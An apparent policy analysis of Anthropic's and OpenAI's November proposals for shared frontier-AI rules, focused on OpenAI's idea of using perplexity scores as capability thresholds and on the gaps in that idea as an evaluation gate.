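Anthropic and OpenAI both called for common rules on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require testing and place evaluators inside companies. The law would also block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose that companies agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and adjust these limits as safety methods improve. Before its models passed each agreed threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Common standards would keep careful companies from losing ground to less careful ones. OpenAI says it made its own pauses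 without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki published on 22 November, gives the company's scores as logarithms:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

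A lower score means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the scores correspond to these probabilities:

| Point on the scale | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve important open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

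The average is geometric, so one very bad guess lowers it a lot. Small changes in the score have come with large changes in ability, but Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

The proposal is incomplete as a design for an evaluation gate. OpenAI gives no value for the first threshold, and Pachocki does not propose the range of 0.68 to 0.70 as a limit. The condition for passing the threshold would concern how well people can understand and monitor the models. Pachocki suggests a successor to today's methods of monitoring written reasoning as one possible milestone, but he sets no test or pass mark. OpenAI also names no one to verify the results. InfoCom notes that the November post leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have. The default is clearer, since developers would commit to staying below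 a limit until they had met its condition.

An operator could measure perplexity quite easily by running a fixed text through each saved checkpoint. Comparing scores across companies is harder. OpenAI's scores come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so they would first have to convert their scores to a common unit, such as the score per character. An auditor would also have to keep the test text secret, and the signed tests that Schnabl and colleagues built could make that possible.

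Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a threshold because it also reflects better training methods. A developer that reached the same score with a tenth of the chips would still meet a perplexity threshold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason but is not sure it is the right measure for setting limits.

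Perplexity reflects little of what happens after the first stage of training. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its score. For example, OpenAI plans to build new versions on the base model of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. These would all start from the same base score, regardless of how honestly or dangerously they later behaved. A shared threshold would therefore need separate tests after reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not said what its "other evaluations" would be.
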